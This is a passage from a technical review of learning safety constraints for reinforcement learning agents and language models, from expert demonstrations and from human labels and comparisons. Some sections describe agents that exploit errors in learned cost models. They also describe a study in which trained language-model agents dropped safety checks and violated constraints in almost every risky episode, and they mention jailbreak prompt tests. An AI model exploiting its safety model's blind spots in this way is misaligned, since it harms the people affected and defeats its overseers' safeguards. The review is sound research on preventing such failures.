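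4. Return to step 1 with the new ζ.

Step 3 follows from the likelihood formula. The direction that increases the likelihood fastest is the average gradient of log ζ over the expert's paths minus its average over the policy's paths. Malik and colleagues consider only hard constraints, but the budget in step 1 still cannot be exactly zero. The network never outputs exactly 1, so every action has a small positive cost and no policy could meet a budget of zero.

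In the bridge example, the first policy takes the lower bridge. The expert's demonstrations use only the upper bridge, so the algorithm lowers ζ on the lower bridge, which raises the cost there, and the next policy takes the upper bridge. If a third crossing were quicker than the expert's, a later policy would try it and the algorithm would raise its cost too. The process ends when the policy behaves like the expert.

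Training a policy is by far the slowest part, so Malik and colleagues adjust ζ several times for each policy they train. To correct for the outdated recordings, they weight each recorded step by the ratio of the new ζ to the old one. They train a new policy once the old one differs too much from the policy implied by the new ζ.

A regulariser replaces the stopping rule. It subtracts a penalty proportional to 1 − ζ, summed over both groups of paths, so the network assigns a cost only where this makes the demonstrations sufficiently more likely. The penalty's weight must again be chosen, and a larger weight produces fewer constraints.

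### The three-level game

The same search can be written as a game. Let J(π, f) be the expected cumulative value of a function f under policy π, and let π_E be the expert's policy. Leaving out the randomness bonus and the terms for a fixed budget, the formulation in the survey by Liu and colleagues becomes

max over c, max over λ, min over π of J(π_E, r − λc) − J(π, r − λc)

The expression is the expert's lead over the learner once both have paid for their costs. Rearranged, it is

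[J(π_E, r) − J(π, r)] + λ[J(π, c) − J(π_E, c)]

The policy π minimises the lead by maximising reward minus the penalty λc. The multiplier λ rises whenever the learner incurs more cost than the expert, so the expert's cost acts as the limit. The cost function c maximises the second bracket by assigning cost to states that the learner visits and the expert does not. *Learning Neural Control Barrier Functions from Expert Demonstrations using Inverse Constraint Learning* (2025) therefore describes the learned cost as a classifier that separates the states visited by the two policies.

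Suppose the lower bridge is worth 2 and the upper bridge 1. With no cost, the learner takes the lower bridge and the expert's lead is 1 − 2 = −1. If c is 1 on the lower bridge, the lead is λ − 1 when the learner goes there and 0 when it takes the upper bridge. Once λ reaches 1, the learner can no longer push the lead below zero. No choice of c and λ can guarantee a lead above zero, because the learner can always copy the expert. Placing the cost on the upper bridge instead would penalize the expert and leave the lead at −1 or lower.

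If there were a third route worth 0, the learner would not choose it whether or not c covered it. The game alone therefore cannot determine whether c should cover such routes, so a regulariser has to. Also, λ and c appear only as a product, so one could learn λc as a single term, which turns the game into ordinary inverse reinforcement learning.

### Soft constraints

Everything so far concerns hard constraints. Under a soft constraint, such as an average of at most three units of energy per trip, the expert may exceed three units on some trips. Treating each of those trips as proof that high consumption is permitted would miss the constraint. *Learning Soft Constraints from Constrained Expert Demonstrations* (Gaurav, Rezaee and colleagues, 2022) proposed what it describes as the first method for learning soft constraints. The method fixes the budget in advance and learns only the cost, since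 multiplying both by the same positive number leaves the constraint unchanged.

The method alternates between two optimisations and keeps a collection of policies. It first finds the highest-reward policy whose cost is within the budget and adds it to the collection. It then chooses a new cost function that maximises the lowest cost of any policy in the collection, while keeping the expert's average cost within the budget. This pushes the policies that earn more reward than the expert over the budget, one by one.

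Gaurav and colleagues proved that this procedure ends with a policy that behaves like the expert, provided that rewards are never negative, the number of policies is finite and no other policy earns exactly the expert's reward. If the procedure stopped at some other policy, every policy in the collection would have to earn more than the expert's, because the expert's policy was within the budget throughout. A cost proportional to the reward could then put all of them over the budget. With a budget of 10, for example, an expert who earns 100 would incur a cost of 10, and a policy that earns 120 would incur 12. Since this cost function excludes every policy in the collection, the second optimisation could not have been finished.

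The theorem guarantees that the agent will reproduce the expert's behaviour, but nothing else. The cost function in the proof penalizes the agent only for earning more reward than the expert did, so it contains no information about hazards. An agent could therefore reproduce the demonstrations perfectly under a cost function that would be useless in any other setting.

The practical version lacks the guarantee. It raises the average cost of a weighted mixture of all the policies found so far, which is easier to compute than raising the cost of the policy with the lowest cost. It gives less weight to paths that resemble the expert's, because otherwise the algorithm would raise and lower the cost of the same behaviour. Gaurav and colleagues also replaced the Lagrange multiplier with a fixed penalty on any excess over the budget. When they adjusted the cost function with a multiplier, it oscillated,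 and the share of demonstrations that satisfied the learned constraint rose at first and then declined.

### The first experiments

Malik and colleagues first tested ICRL on a small racetrack where an agent earns 3 points each time it drives onto a marked tile. The designers intended the agent to drive laps, but an agent trained on the reward alone moves back and forth on one tile and collects more points than the expert, who drives laps. The other two tasks used simulated robots, the two-legged HalfCheetah and the four-legged Ant, both of which can move backwards more easily than forwards. The hidden constraint forbade them to go more than three units behind the starting line. In all three tasks, agents trained with ICRL reached the expert's level.

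A rival method, GAIL-Constraint, did too. It adapts a well-known imitation technique that trains a classifier to tell the expert's behaviour from the learner's, and it adds the classifier's output to the reward. A simpler classifier, trained once on expert and unconstrained paths, did much worse.

The difference between ICRL and its rival appeared only when Malik and colleagues gave the constraints learned from the Ant to other robots. One was an Ant with two legs disabled, and the other was a simple point-shaped robot with a different task, driving in a circle. Because the point robot has little in common with the Ant except position, they relearned the constraint for it using only the Ant's position. With ICRL's constraint, both new robots reached expert-level reward. With the constraints from the other two methods, they committed no violations but earned less reward than robots that ignored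 the constraints entirely. Those methods had forbidden far too much, but this did not affect the original Ant's results because it needed only the behaviour that the expert had demonstrated.

The result supports the conjecture of Ray and colleagues that a learned cost can be reused beyond the task it was learned from. But the test was easy, because the constraint was a straight line on the ground that stayed in the same place for every robot.

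Gaurav and colleagues later compared the learned cost functions with the true ones directly. The figures are average squared errors over five training runs:

| Task | GAIL-Constraint | ICRL | Gaurav and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grid A | 0.31 | 0.11 | 0.08 |
| Grid B | 0.25 | 0.21 | 0.04 |
| Pole balancing, keep right | 0.12 | 0.21 | 0.02 |
| Pole balancing, keep to the middle | 0.25 | 0.27 | 0.08 |
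| Ant | 0.17 | 0.41 | 0.07 |
| HalfCheetah | 0.20 | 0.35 | 0.05 |

The true costs are 0 or 1, so a network that output 0.5 everywhere would score 0.25. ICRL did worse than that in three of the six tasks, including both robots on which it had originally succeeded. Gaurav and colleagues had made the robot constraint harder by moving the line from three units behind the start to one unit behind it. They also acknowledge that ICRL may need tuning for each task, which they did not do here. But a method that works only after such tuning is hard to use when the true constraint is unknown, because nobody can check the result.

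A more accurate cost function did not always produce behaviour closer to the expert's. On HalfCheetah, ICRL's cost function had a much larger error than theirs, but its agent stayed closer to the expert's pattern of movement. Both agents' results varied widely between runs.

A little randomness in the environment reduced the error of Gaurav and colleagues' method. On Grid A, the error fell from 0.08 to 0.02 when the agent slipped in a random direction 10 per cent of the time, apparently because the slips took the agent through more of the grid. When it slipped 50 per cent of the time, the error was back to 0.08.

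They also learned a cost from about 100 trajectories recorded in real traffic on German highways. It depends on a car's speed and its distance from the vehicle in front. The learned cost required 60 to 80 metres between the centres of the two cars at 72 km/h and 125 to 150 metres at about 144 km/h, which is three to four seconds in both cases. This is a sensible rule that the algorithm was not given in advance. There is no true cost function to compare it with, but the other two methods assigned high costs to more of the situations the recorded drivers had been in.

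A second set of about 1,000 recordings covered lane changes. The method learned that a car far from its target lane should move towards it. It learned nothing about safe gaps, because Gaurav and colleagues had selected lane changes with no other vehicles nearby. A cost function can only reflect the situations in the demonstrations and the variables its designers supply.

### Where the benchmarks stand

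Liu and colleagues survey later methods that relaxed several of these assumptions. The original likelihood formula assumes an environment without randomness, so in a random one it would treat a lucky outcome as something the expert had chosen. Newer versions model the expert's choice at each step, using only what the expert could have known at the time. Other methods deal with scarce demonstrations. VICRL estimates a probability distribution over the feasibility of each action, where ICRL estimates a single value. A confidence-aware method lets the user select a probability and returns a constraint that is at least as strict as the true one with that probability.

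On harder tasks the results are still poor. In *Learning to maintain safety through expert demonstrations in settings with unknown constraints*, Papadopoulos and Vouros (2026) had people control simulated robots from a keyboard in four Safety-Gymnasium tasks, and gave each learning method 40 of these demonstrations per task. The people incurred no cost. The researchers' own method, SafeQIL, lowers the estimated value of actions in states that look unlike the demonstrated ones, without inferring a cost function. The table gives average reward, then average cost. They ran ICRL with two groups of settings, and the table shows the one with the lower cost.

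| Task | Human | No constraint | ICRL | VICRL | SafeQIL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reach a goal among hazards | 11.4 / 0 | 27.5 / 49 | −0.5 / 43 | 21.9 / 63 | 5.3 / 34 |
| Circle within boundaries | 24.3 / 0 | 58.8 / 392 | 8.2 / 34 | 26.3 / 5 | 27.1 / 29 |
| Press buttons | 14.1 / 0 | 19.5 / 299 | −15.8 / 146 | −14.1 / 35 | −3.8 / 70 |
| Push a box | 7.5 / 0 | 1.5 / 245 | 1.2 / 179 | −9.1 / 56 | −0.6 / 57 |

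VICRL did well on the circle task, where the constraint is a fixed boundary much like the line in the Ant experiment. It matched the human reward at a cost of about 5, the only result here below the budget of 25 that Ray and colleagues set for Safety Gym. On the button and box tasks, it reduced cost mainly by failing at the task. In the goal task, ICRL's other settings produced a reward of 23.2 and a cost of 62.6, while the same underlying algorithm with no constraint had 23.6 and 61.0, so the learned cost had practically no effect. Each figure is an average over three training runs, some of which differed greatly, so small gaps between methods mean little, but the gap between every method and the human demonstrators is substantial.

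Papadopoulos and Vouros attribute part of the problem to multiplying feasibilities along a path. If every step has a feasibility of 0.99, a path of 100 steps has a feasibility of only 0.37, and one doubtful step can make the whole path seem infeasible. This makes some agents overcautious. In other cases, the agent takes a path with uncertain steps anyway because the expected reward is so high.

ICRL also needs unsafe behaviour to learn from, because it has to train a policy that crosses the lower bridge before it can learn that the bridge is forbidden. ICSDICE, an offline method, learns from fixed recordings, but some of these come from policies that may have broken the constraint, and someone had to run those policies to record them.

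Zhang and colleagues remove that requirement by generating the violations in a model. Their method, CF-KKT, first trains a network on the expert's demonstrations to predict the next state. It then takes short stretches of the demonstrations, changes the expert's actions at random, and predicts where the changed actions would lead. If a changed stretch has a higher predicted total reward than the original, the lemma implies that it violates a constraint, and the method raises the cost along it. A further term is based on the fact that, at a constrained optimum, any small change that would increase reward must violate the constraint.

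In four simulated mazes, robots that planned their routes with the learned constraints spent 4 to 9 per cent of their time in violation, compared with 14 to 21 per cent for ICSDICE. Three of the results on simulated robots, in violations per 1,000 steps, were:

| Robot task | ICSDICE | CF-KKT |
|---|---|---|
| Ant, first task | 87.5 | 2.8 |
| Ant with a blocked region | 82.3 | 15.3 |
| Hopper with a blocked region | 110.6 | 17.6 |

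CF-KKT had 35 to 97 per cent fewer violations than ICSDICE in each of the five robot tasks, although ICSDICE had five times as much data, including unsafe data. In the first Ant task, CF-KKT also earned about 10 per cent less reward. These are the best recent results for learning constraints from safe demonstrations alone, but they rest on two approximations. The lemma requires an optimal expert and exact predictions, and the method has neither. The method also raises the average cost of a whole stretch of steps when the lemma implies a violation at only one of them, so some permitted states become costly too.

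Inferring a constraint is much easier when its form is known in advance. Zhang and colleagues tested a simpler version of their method on the HalfCheetah, specifying that the hidden constraint was a line across its path and leaving only the position to be estimated. From a single demonstration, this version estimated the position as −2.98, close to the true value of −3. ICSDICE, given the same information and more data, estimated −1.23, which would have excluded a large permitted area. On the Ant, however, the simpler version placed the same line at −2.05. Zhang and colleagues link this error to demonstrations that fit the conditions for an optimal expert less well.

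## Learning costs from human judgements

Inferring a constraint from demonstrations requires an expert who performs the task about as well as the constraint allows. Judging behaviour takes much less skill. Someone who can't steer a robot arm can still see that it swung too close to a bystander. People can give such judgements as labels, which mark a piece of behaviour as safe or unsafe, or as comparisons, which pick the safer of two. An "unsafe" label on a long recording doesn't show when the behaviour became unsafe, and a comparison doesn't show whether either recording was acceptable.

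### Assigning blame to single steps

In RLSF, the method of Chirra and colleagues, the evaluator labels segments of a trajectory (a recorded sequence of states and actions) because labelling every step of a drive would take too long. A segment counts as unsafe if anything unsafe happened in it.

A segment is safe only if all its steps are, so its probability of being safe is the product of the probabilities for the single steps. As in ICRL, such a product collapses towards zero over many steps, which here makes training unstable. Chirra and colleagues therefore used a cruder rule. Every step inherits the label of its segment, and a neural network learns to classify single steps from the inherited labels. An unsafe step always inherits the right label, because it makes any segment that contains it unsafe. A safe step inherits "safe" from some segments and "unsafe" from others. With enough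 data, the network's estimate that a step is safe approaches

p(s, a) = g / (g + b)

where g is how often the step occurs in safe segments and b is how often it occurs in unsafe ones. The step gets a cost of 1 if p is below one half and 0 otherwise.

Suppose a stretch of road before a dangerous junction appears in 100 labelled segments, and in 60 of them the car goes on to do something unsafe. Then p is 0.4, and the stretch gets a cost of 1 even though it is harmless. If the labels cover every state, the only errors are safe states being given a cost, so an agent that stays within the budget on the learned cost also stays within it on the true cost. These errors make the agent overcautious, but less so when the segments are shorter.

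Chirra and colleagues tested RLSF on 11 simulated robot tasks, with a script in place of the human evaluator. It came within about 80 per cent of the best run of a Lagrangian agent that had the true cost function in seven of them. One label per episode was enough for the tasks that limited only a robot's position or speed. The four tasks with small obstacles needed a label for every step, because the robot touched each obstacle only briefly. Simulated driving, the example that Chirra and colleagues use to motivate learned costs, also needed a label for every step, because the untrained car was so unsafe that an evaluator would have marked every long segment unsafe.

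Low and Kumar (2025), in *TRACES*, use one label for each trajectory and assume that the budget is also unknown. After every step, their network estimates the probability that the trajectory so far is still safe. The score for a step is the new estimate divided by the previous one, so a step scores 1 if the estimate stays at 0.9 and one third if it falls from 0.9 to 0.3. The product of the scores is the estimated probability that the whole trajectory is safe, so a single label can train all of them. Taking the negative logarithm of each score turns the product into a sum of costs, with the highest costs on the steps that reduced the estimate most. A standard Lagrangian algorithm can then keep that sum within a budget. Low and Kumar set the budget so that about 90 per cent of trajectories should be safe.

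Their agents kept the true average cost below the hidden budget of 25 in all 12 simulated tasks, again with scripted labels. But the learned cost usually peaks just after the running total of violations reaches 25, with smaller peaks after other violations. The violation that exhausts the budget gets most of the blame, even though it was no worse than the first one. This is consistent with the labels, which record only whether the total went over the limit. The learned cost is therefore a better guide to when a trajectory became unacceptable than to which states are dangerous.

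### When to ask

RLSF reduces the number of labels it needs by showing the evaluator only trajectories with enough unfamiliar states. It converts each state into a short binary code, so that similar states tend to share a code, and counts how often each code has appeared in the trajectories already shown to the evaluator. A state is novel if its code has a count of zero, and RLSF shows the evaluator any trajectory with more than a set number of novel states. The reasoning is that a network is most likely to be wrong about states it was never trained on. Requests also become less frequent without a schedule, because the agent reaches fewer new states as training goes on.

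In tests, this rule produced better results with about 1,950 queries than random or uncertainty-based selection did with 2,000. However, once the harmless road before the junction has appeared in the feedback, it no longer counts as novel, so the rule gives no reason to ask about it again even if its learned cost is wrong.

Low and Kumar choose which trajectories to label based on how uncertain the network's scores are. Labelling every training trajectory instead did not clearly improve the results.

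### Judging imagined behaviour

RLSF and TraCeS can learn only about hazards that an agent has already reached. Reddy, Dragan and colleagues (2019), in *Learning Human Objectives by Evaluating Hypothetical Behavior*, proposed asking about imagined behaviour instead. Jan Leike, then at DeepMind, was one of the co-authors. Their method, ReQueST, first trains a model of the environment and then uses it to generate trajectories that nobody has carried out. It searches for four kinds:

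- trajectories on which several copies of the reward model disagree
- trajectories with the highest predicted reward
- trajectories with the lowest predicted reward, which are likely to include unsafe states
- trajectories unlike any that the user has labelled

In ReQueST, the user labels each step as good, neutral or unsafe, and each label has a fixed reward. ReQueST therefore learns a single reward function with no separate cost function, but the same labels could train one.

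In one experiment, an agent had to reach a goal in one corner of a map and avoid a trap near the opposite corner. It started beside the goal during training and beside the trap during testing. ReQueST classified every unsafe state correctly without visiting any, and its agent never entered the trap. Agents that learned from real behaviour had rarely encountered the trap in training and failed 75 per cent of the time. The researchers had designed the map to have this effect, and a simulated user answered the questions without error. The researchers also let the imagined trajectories jump to positions the agent could not have reached by moving normally, because the task required it.

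*Safe Deep RL in 3D Environments using Human Feedback* (Rahtz, Varma and colleagues, 2022) repeated the idea with real people and a more realistic scene, where an agent collects apples on a platform and can fall off the edge. Contractors, told to stay safe, spent 160 hours exploring the platform, and a network learned from their recordings to predict what the agent would see next. Contractors then spent only another 10 hours judging videos generated by the network. For each video, a contractor drew a curve showing how good or bad each moment was, with negative values close to the edge.

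The resulting agent ate two of the three apples on average. The whole process involved 3 to 20 times fewer falls than ordinary reinforcement learning, and most of those were contractors' mistakes while exploring. When Rahtz and colleagues removed every recording that contained a fall and repeated the training, the agent was about as safe as before. This suggests that people can teach an agent to avoid a hazard by marking the approach to it, even when the learned simulator has no example of the harm.

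### Comparisons and the missing threshold

People often find it easier to say which of two trajectories is safer than to rate either one. The usual way to learn from such comparisons is the Bradley–Terry model, which dates from 1952. If C(τ) is the total cost of trajectory τ, then

P(τ₁ is judged safer than τ₂) = 1 / (1 + exp(C(τ₁) − C(τ₂)))

If τ₁ and τ₂ have equal costs, the probability that a person chooses τ₁ is one half. If the cost of τ₁ is 2 lower, the probability is 0.88. Training adjusts the cost function to make the choices people made as likely as possible.

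The formula depends only on the difference between the two costs, so drives with costs of 1, 2 and 5 produce the same comparisons as drives with costs of 101, 102 and 105. But with a budget of 3, two of the first three drives are acceptable and none of the second three are. Even a perfect ranking therefore doesn't determine which drives are unsafe.

The standard solution is to collect safe/unsafe labels too, and to treat each label as a comparison with an imaginary trajectory that lies exactly on the limit. If that trajectory has a cost of zero, the probability that τ is safe is 1 / (1 + exp(C(τ))). Training then pushes the costs of safe trajectories below zero and those of unsafe ones above it, and the budget for the learned cost is zero.

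### Underestimating rare, large costs

Li and colleagues, who developed a method called PbCRL, argue that this is still not enough. Whether the average cost meets a limit depends on how far the unsafe trajectories exceed it, which neither rankings nor labels record. Suppose the true limit is 20, nine trajectories cost 15 each and one costs 100. The average is 23.5, so the agent is over the limit. A learned cost function might assign −1 to each safe trajectory and +3 to the unsafe one. It ranks and classifies the trajectories correctly, but its average is −0.6, which wrongly indicates that the agent is within the limit.

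Li and colleagues claim that such errors are systematic. True costs are often heavy-tailed (a few trajectories have far higher costs than the rest) because one failure leads to others. A robot that has hit an obstacle, for example, is likely to stay in a hazardous position for some time. Costs learned with the Bradley–Terry model tend to be distributed more symmetrically, so their average is too low and the agent takes too many risks.

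PbCRL counters this with what Li and colleagues call a dead zone. The learned cost of a trajectory labelled unsafe must exceed a positive number δ instead of zero, so the formula uses C − δ in place of C. With δ = 1, an unsafe trajectory with a learned cost of 1 has a 0.50 probability of matching its label, compared with 0.73 without the dead zone, and training increases its cost almost twice as strongly. In the ten-trip example, raising the unsafe trip's cost from +3 to +10 would bring the average to 0.1 and reveal the violation.

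The method first trains the cost function on existing comparisons and labels. While the agent learns, people label small batches of its new behaviour. If the cost function predicts fewer violations than people report, δ increases. Another term in the training objective rewards differences between the learned costs, which gives the agent a clearer signal.

Li and colleagues proved that, in training, every unsafe trajectory has a higher learned cost with the dead zone than without it. This makes high costs more common, but the result would also hold if all unsafe costs rose by the same amount. The proof therefore doesn't establish that the method learns which violations are severe.

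They compared PbCRL with RLSF and with PPO-BT, which learns from comparisons and labels without a dead zone. Each entry below gives the average reward followed by the true average cost over five training runs.

| Task (budget) | True cost known | PbCRL | PPO-BT | RLSF |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah (5) | 2,619 / 4.82 | 2,367 / 4.66 | 2,494 / 5.58 | 2,084 / 3.26 |
| Walker (5) | 3,057 / 4.88 | 2,659 / 4.62 | 2,807 / 4.91 | 2,415 / 3.66 |
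| Humanoid (5) | 5,876 / 5.03 | 5,247 / 4.85 | 5,948 / 5.89 | 4,816 / 4.05 |
| Goal (20) | 23.50 / 20.70 | 23.41 / 18.50 | 24.26 / 26.97 | 5.78 / 8.20 |
| Push (35) | 4.77 / 36.17 | 3.20 / 34.86 | 4.09 / 41.85 | 1.07 / 20.05 |
| Button (40) | 8.96 / 38.25 | 8.73 / 37.51 | 9.01 / 50.78 | −2.01 / 4.26 |

PbCRL stayed within budget in all six tasks, while PPO-BT exceeded it in five. The first three tasks are weak evidence because the differences in cost are smaller than the variation between runs. The last three, in which a robot moves among obstacles, are more convincing, and collisions there can plausibly lead to further collisions. In two simulated driving tasks with a budget of 0.1, PbCRL's costs were 0.07 and 0.08, and PPO-BT again exceeded the budget.

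RLSF was far too cautious in the obstacle tasks, as its theory predicts when labels cover long segments. Chirra and colleagues had used single-step labels and a looser budget. On their version of the Goal task, with the same simple robot, they had reached 94 per cent of the best reward achieved with a known cost.

The learned costs also support the proposed explanation. On the Goal task, the distance between the learned and true cost distributions was 16.8 for PbCRL and 42.7 for PPO-BT. Li and colleagues also tried the simpler remedy of giving PPO-BT a stricter budget, which reduced the true cost but gave a worse balance of reward and safety. Their own remedy needs tuning too, since a δ of 0.1 was too small to help much and a δ of 2 made the agent overcautious. They also assumed that the feedback contained no mistakes, although real evaluators can make them.

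### What a total cost leaves out

Even an accurate total cost can hide the difference between one long violation and many brief ones. Eckel, Zhang and Bödecker (2024), in *Revisiting Safe Exploration in Safe Reinforcement learning*, object that the usual measure treats rare, severe events the same as frequent, mild ones. In their example, two paths past a forbidden zone have similar total costs, but one stays inside the zone for eight steps in a row, while the other never stays for more than three.

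Eckel and colleagues propose a measure called expected maximum consecutive cost steps, or EMCC. It divides the longest unbroken run of violations in each episode by the episode's length, keeps the highest value in each batch of episodes, and averages these values over a period of training. They usually average only the worst tenth of these values.

In one task, two algorithms each violated the constraint in 11 per cent of all training steps. In the last third of training, though, their EMCC values were 0.20 and 0.50, so the second was still violating the constraint for much longer at a time.

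EMCC measures how long violations last, which is only one aspect of their severity. A fatal crash that takes one step scores the same as one step over a painted line. The measure can also favour an agent that ignores the constraint but keeps each violation short. One algorithm learned to drive through the forbidden zone by the shortest route, and it had some of the lowest EMCC values even though its total cost was nearly twice the limit. Learned costs miss differences in severity earlier, when the judgements are collected, if evaluators can answer only "safe" or "unsafe" and so cannot report that one violation was much worse than another.

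### Separate judgements for language models

Developers commonly train language models with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People compare pairs of responses, a reward model learns to predict their choices, and the language model learns to produce responses that the reward model scores highly. A single comparison combines helpfulness and safety, even when the two conflict. If a user asks how to become a serial killer, a detailed plan is more helpful than a refusal but less safe.

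In *Safe RLHF* (Dai, Pan and colleagues, 2024), annotators ranked responses separately for helpfulness and harmlessness, and labelled a response safe only if it posed no risk in any of 14 categories. The helpfulness rankings trained a reward model. The harmlessness rankings and safety labels trained a cost model, with zero as the threshold between safe and unsafe responses. The Lagrangian method then combined the two models. Annotators agreed more often on the separate questions (69 per cent for helpfulness and 67 per cent for safety) than on a single overall preference (62 per cent). After three rounds of training, the share of harmful responses to test prompts had fallen from 53 per cent to 2.5 per cent, and people also rated the model as more helpful.

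Dai and colleagues first constrained the cost of every response, but this was hard to enforce, so they constrained the average cost instead. An average limit of zero can still allow some harmful responses, because safe responses have negative costs that offset them.

Pandit, Ganguly and colleagues (2025), in *Certifiable Safe RLHF*, object to learning costs from comparisons. When both responses are harmless, the Bradley–Terry model still raises the cost of whichever is slightly less safe. Five responses to one prompt give ten comparisons but only five labels, so the comparisons can outweigh the labels and push a safe response's cost over the threshold. Pandit and colleagues also found that the Safe RLHF cost model reacted to keywords. It gave an unsafe rating to a reply that only told a novelist to call a locksmith.

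Their own cost model uses no comparisons. It learned from 2,500 responses that people had labelled as safe or unsafe, whatever the user's apparent intention. They also replaced the Lagrange multiplier with a fixed penalty that applies only above the limit. With R for average reward, C for average cost and d for the limit, the language model maximises

R − λ max(0, C − d)

This avoids the problem that an ordinary fixed penalty has with soft constraints. In the earlier example of a risky and a safe act with a budget of 0.3, an agent that takes the risk with probability p scores 4 + 6p − λ max(0, p − 0.3). For any λ above 6, the score rises until p reaches 0.3 and then falls, so the best policy uses the whole budget and no more. This works because the penalty depends on the average over many choices rather than on each act.

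Pandit and colleagues prove a general version. For example, if rewards lie between 0 and 10, a λ of 100 keeps the average cost within 0.1 of the limit. The guarantee covers only the best possible policy and applies to the learned cost, not actual harm. In practice, they chose a moderate λ by experiment, without using the bound.

People compared the new model's responses with Safe RLHF's on 1,172 prompts and judged the new model's less harmful in 677 cases and more harmful in 455. The advantage looked larger on 120 unseen jailbreak prompts, which try to trick a model into harmful answers. There, 14 of the new model's responses were classified as unsafe, compared with 98 of Safe RLHF's. But the new model's own cost model classified them, so the human comparison is better evidence.

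Dai and colleagues had reached the opposite conclusion about both changes. In their experiments, a cost taken from a safety classifier reduced harm much less than their combined cost model, and none of seven fixed weights matched the adjustable multiplier. The two results don't directly contradict each other, because Dai and colleagues' fixed weights also applied below the limit, and Pandit and colleagues used new labelled data, which may explain part of their improvement. Comparisons may not be the problem, since Li and colleagues kept them and added the dead zone. With a small language model, their method won 82 per cent of harmlessness contests judged by another language model, compared with 77 per cent for Safe RLHF.

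More recent work has focused on the averaging. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (2025) keeps a constraint on the learned cost but requires high confidence that the model meets it. *Safe RLHF Beyond Expectation* (2026) constrains the whole distribution. For any level of cost, the new model must not exceed it more often than a reference model does, so many harmless responses can no longer offset a few very harmful ones. *Every Sample Counts* (2026) goes further and sets a separate constraint for each training example. Another successor, SafeDPO, has no cost model. As *BSO* (2026) explains, SafeDPO reverses every comparison in which people preferred an unsafe response to a safe one, then trains the language model on the corrected comparisons.

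*TAP* (2026), which studies language-model agents that carry out tasks for a user, gives a reason to worry about averages. Acting immediately caused harm in about 10 per cent of training episodes, but in the rest it saved time and earned more reward than checking first. Before training, the agents sometimes checked, but training on average reward removed this habit. On one benchmark, all three models ended up violating the constraint in almost every risky episode.

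### Optimising against the errors

Researchers usually report how often a cost model agrees with people on a set of test cases. A model can agree with people often and still be a poor safeguard, because an agent's behaviour isn't a random sample of the test cases.

Suppose an agent compares many plans, and 20 of them are unsafe but earn more reward than any safe plan. If the cost model misses each unsafe plan with a probability of 5 per cent, independently of the others, the chance that it detects all 20 is 0.95²⁰, or 36 per cent. There is therefore a 64 per cent chance that it misses at least one, in which case an agent that maximises reward will choose an unsafe plan. With 100 such plans, the chance is over 99 per cent. To reduce the chance to 5 per cent with 20 plans, the cost model could miss only about one unsafe plan in 390.

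Average accuracy barely reflects this. A cost model that is wrong about only one of 10,000 plans is 99.99 per cent accurate, but the agent still acts unsafely if that plan is one of the 20.

Real errors are seldom independent. If all 20 plans use the same shortcut, the model may detect all of them or none, and the chance of a failure is closer to 5 per cent. But training continues beyond 20 plans and keeps moving the agent towards plans with high reward and low predicted cost, which can include plans whose cost the model underestimates. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a statistical review, describes the same problem with learned rewards, where a model can be accurate on average over the observed comparisons while optimisation concentrates on the cases it overrates.

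A safety model's accuracy can be a poor guide to how safely a system trained with it will behave. Low and Kumar trained two kinds of safety model to about 95 per cent accuracy. On a hopping robot with a cost budget of 25, agents trained with the step-by-step scores had an average true cost of 17. Agents trained with the other model, which estimated a cost function and a budget directly, averaged 284, although their results varied widely. In Safe RLHF, the cost model's accuracy at telling safe responses from unsafe ones fell from 96 per cent in the first round to 85 per cent in the second, yet the language model became safer. This is probably because the researchers had added prompts designed to provoke harmful answers, which made the test harder and the training data more useful.

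One possible remedy, which Li and colleagues tested, is to collect new labels as the agent's behaviour changes. When they trained the cost function only on existing data, the agent's true cost exceeded the budget on both the Goal task (22.7 against a budget of 20) and the Push task (37.5 against 35). When they collected new labels during training, the true costs were 18.5 and 34.9, both within budget. The drawback is that the agent has to exploit an error before anyone can correct it.

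ReQueST can find some errors in the reward model before any agent acts on it. It searches for the imagined trajectories with the highest predicted reward, which show the behaviour an agent would favour, and the user can then correct the model. In the navigation test, the corrected model rarely mistook a neutral or unsafe state for a good one, whereas models trained on real behaviour had wrongly learned that it was good to continue past the goal towards the trap. For a separate cost model, the equivalent search would look for plans with high reward and low predicted cost. The evidence for this method comes mainly from simulated users. Rahtz and colleagues asked real people a round of such questions, but their main comparisons don't isolate its effect.

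Another option is to train several cost models and reject a plan if any of them classifies it as unsafe. If two models each missed 5 per cent of unsafe plans independently, both would miss the same plan only 0.25 per cent of the time, and the 64 per cent in the example would fall to about 5 per cent. But models trained on the same labels share many mistakes, so the real gain would be smaller.

Some researchers propose doing without the learned model. *Policy Gradient Primal-Dual Method for Safe Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) criticises Safe RLHF for relying on two fitted models, either of which may be wrong. *Provable Zeroth-Order Safe Exploration for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) runs slightly altered versions of a policy, estimates directly from human feedback how to improve it, and aims to keep every version within the constraints during training.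 This leaves no cost model for the agent to exploit, but people have to judge new behaviour throughout training, and the agent can still benefit from any harm they fail to notice.

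## The case for learning the constraint as part of the reward

An agent with a learned cost function also needs a budget, a multiplier and a training procedure that balances the cost against the reward. The alternative is to learn a correction to the reward, so that the agent has only one number to maximise.

### Constraints as part of the objective

In an online discussion of Safety Gym, the AI safety researcher Evan Hubinger described the constraints in constrained optimisation as "just being part of the base objective, only specified slightly differently". The base objective is what training rewards the agent for. On this view, constrained reinforcement learning is mainly a way to specify what the designers want, and it helps with safe exploration only to the extent that it also restricts what the agent tries during training.

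If Hubinger is right, learning a constraint and learning a reward both mean inferring an objective from evidence, so anyone who wants to learn them separately has to show that doing so helps.

A researcher who had worked on Safety Gym predicted that the sharp distinction between accidents and everything else would give way to a spectrum, which also favours a single reward. A robot arm crashing into a table is an accident, but motions that merely wear the arm out faster are also worth avoiding. A graded reward suits such cases at least as well as a limit does.

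Hubinger's point doesn't imply that one reward function can replace a budget. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (2022) lists constrained problems among the challenges to the idea that maximising the expected sum of a single reward can express any goal. The difficulty arises with soft constraints, for example when it is best to take a risky action 30 per cent of the time. The case for a single reward is therefore strongest for hard constraints.

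### Absorbing the multiplier

Hugessen, Wiltzer and Berseth (2024), in *Simplifying Constraint Inference with Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, gave the idea a mathematical form. They began with the game that ICRL solves:

max over c, max over λ, min over π of J(π_E, r − λc) − J(π, r − λc)

As before, J(π, f) is the expected cumulative value of f under policy π, and π_E is the expert's policy. Because λ and c appear only as a product, one can write c′ for λc. Then r − λc becomes r − c′, and the game loses a level:

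max over c′, min over π of J(π_E, r − c′) − J(π, r − c′)

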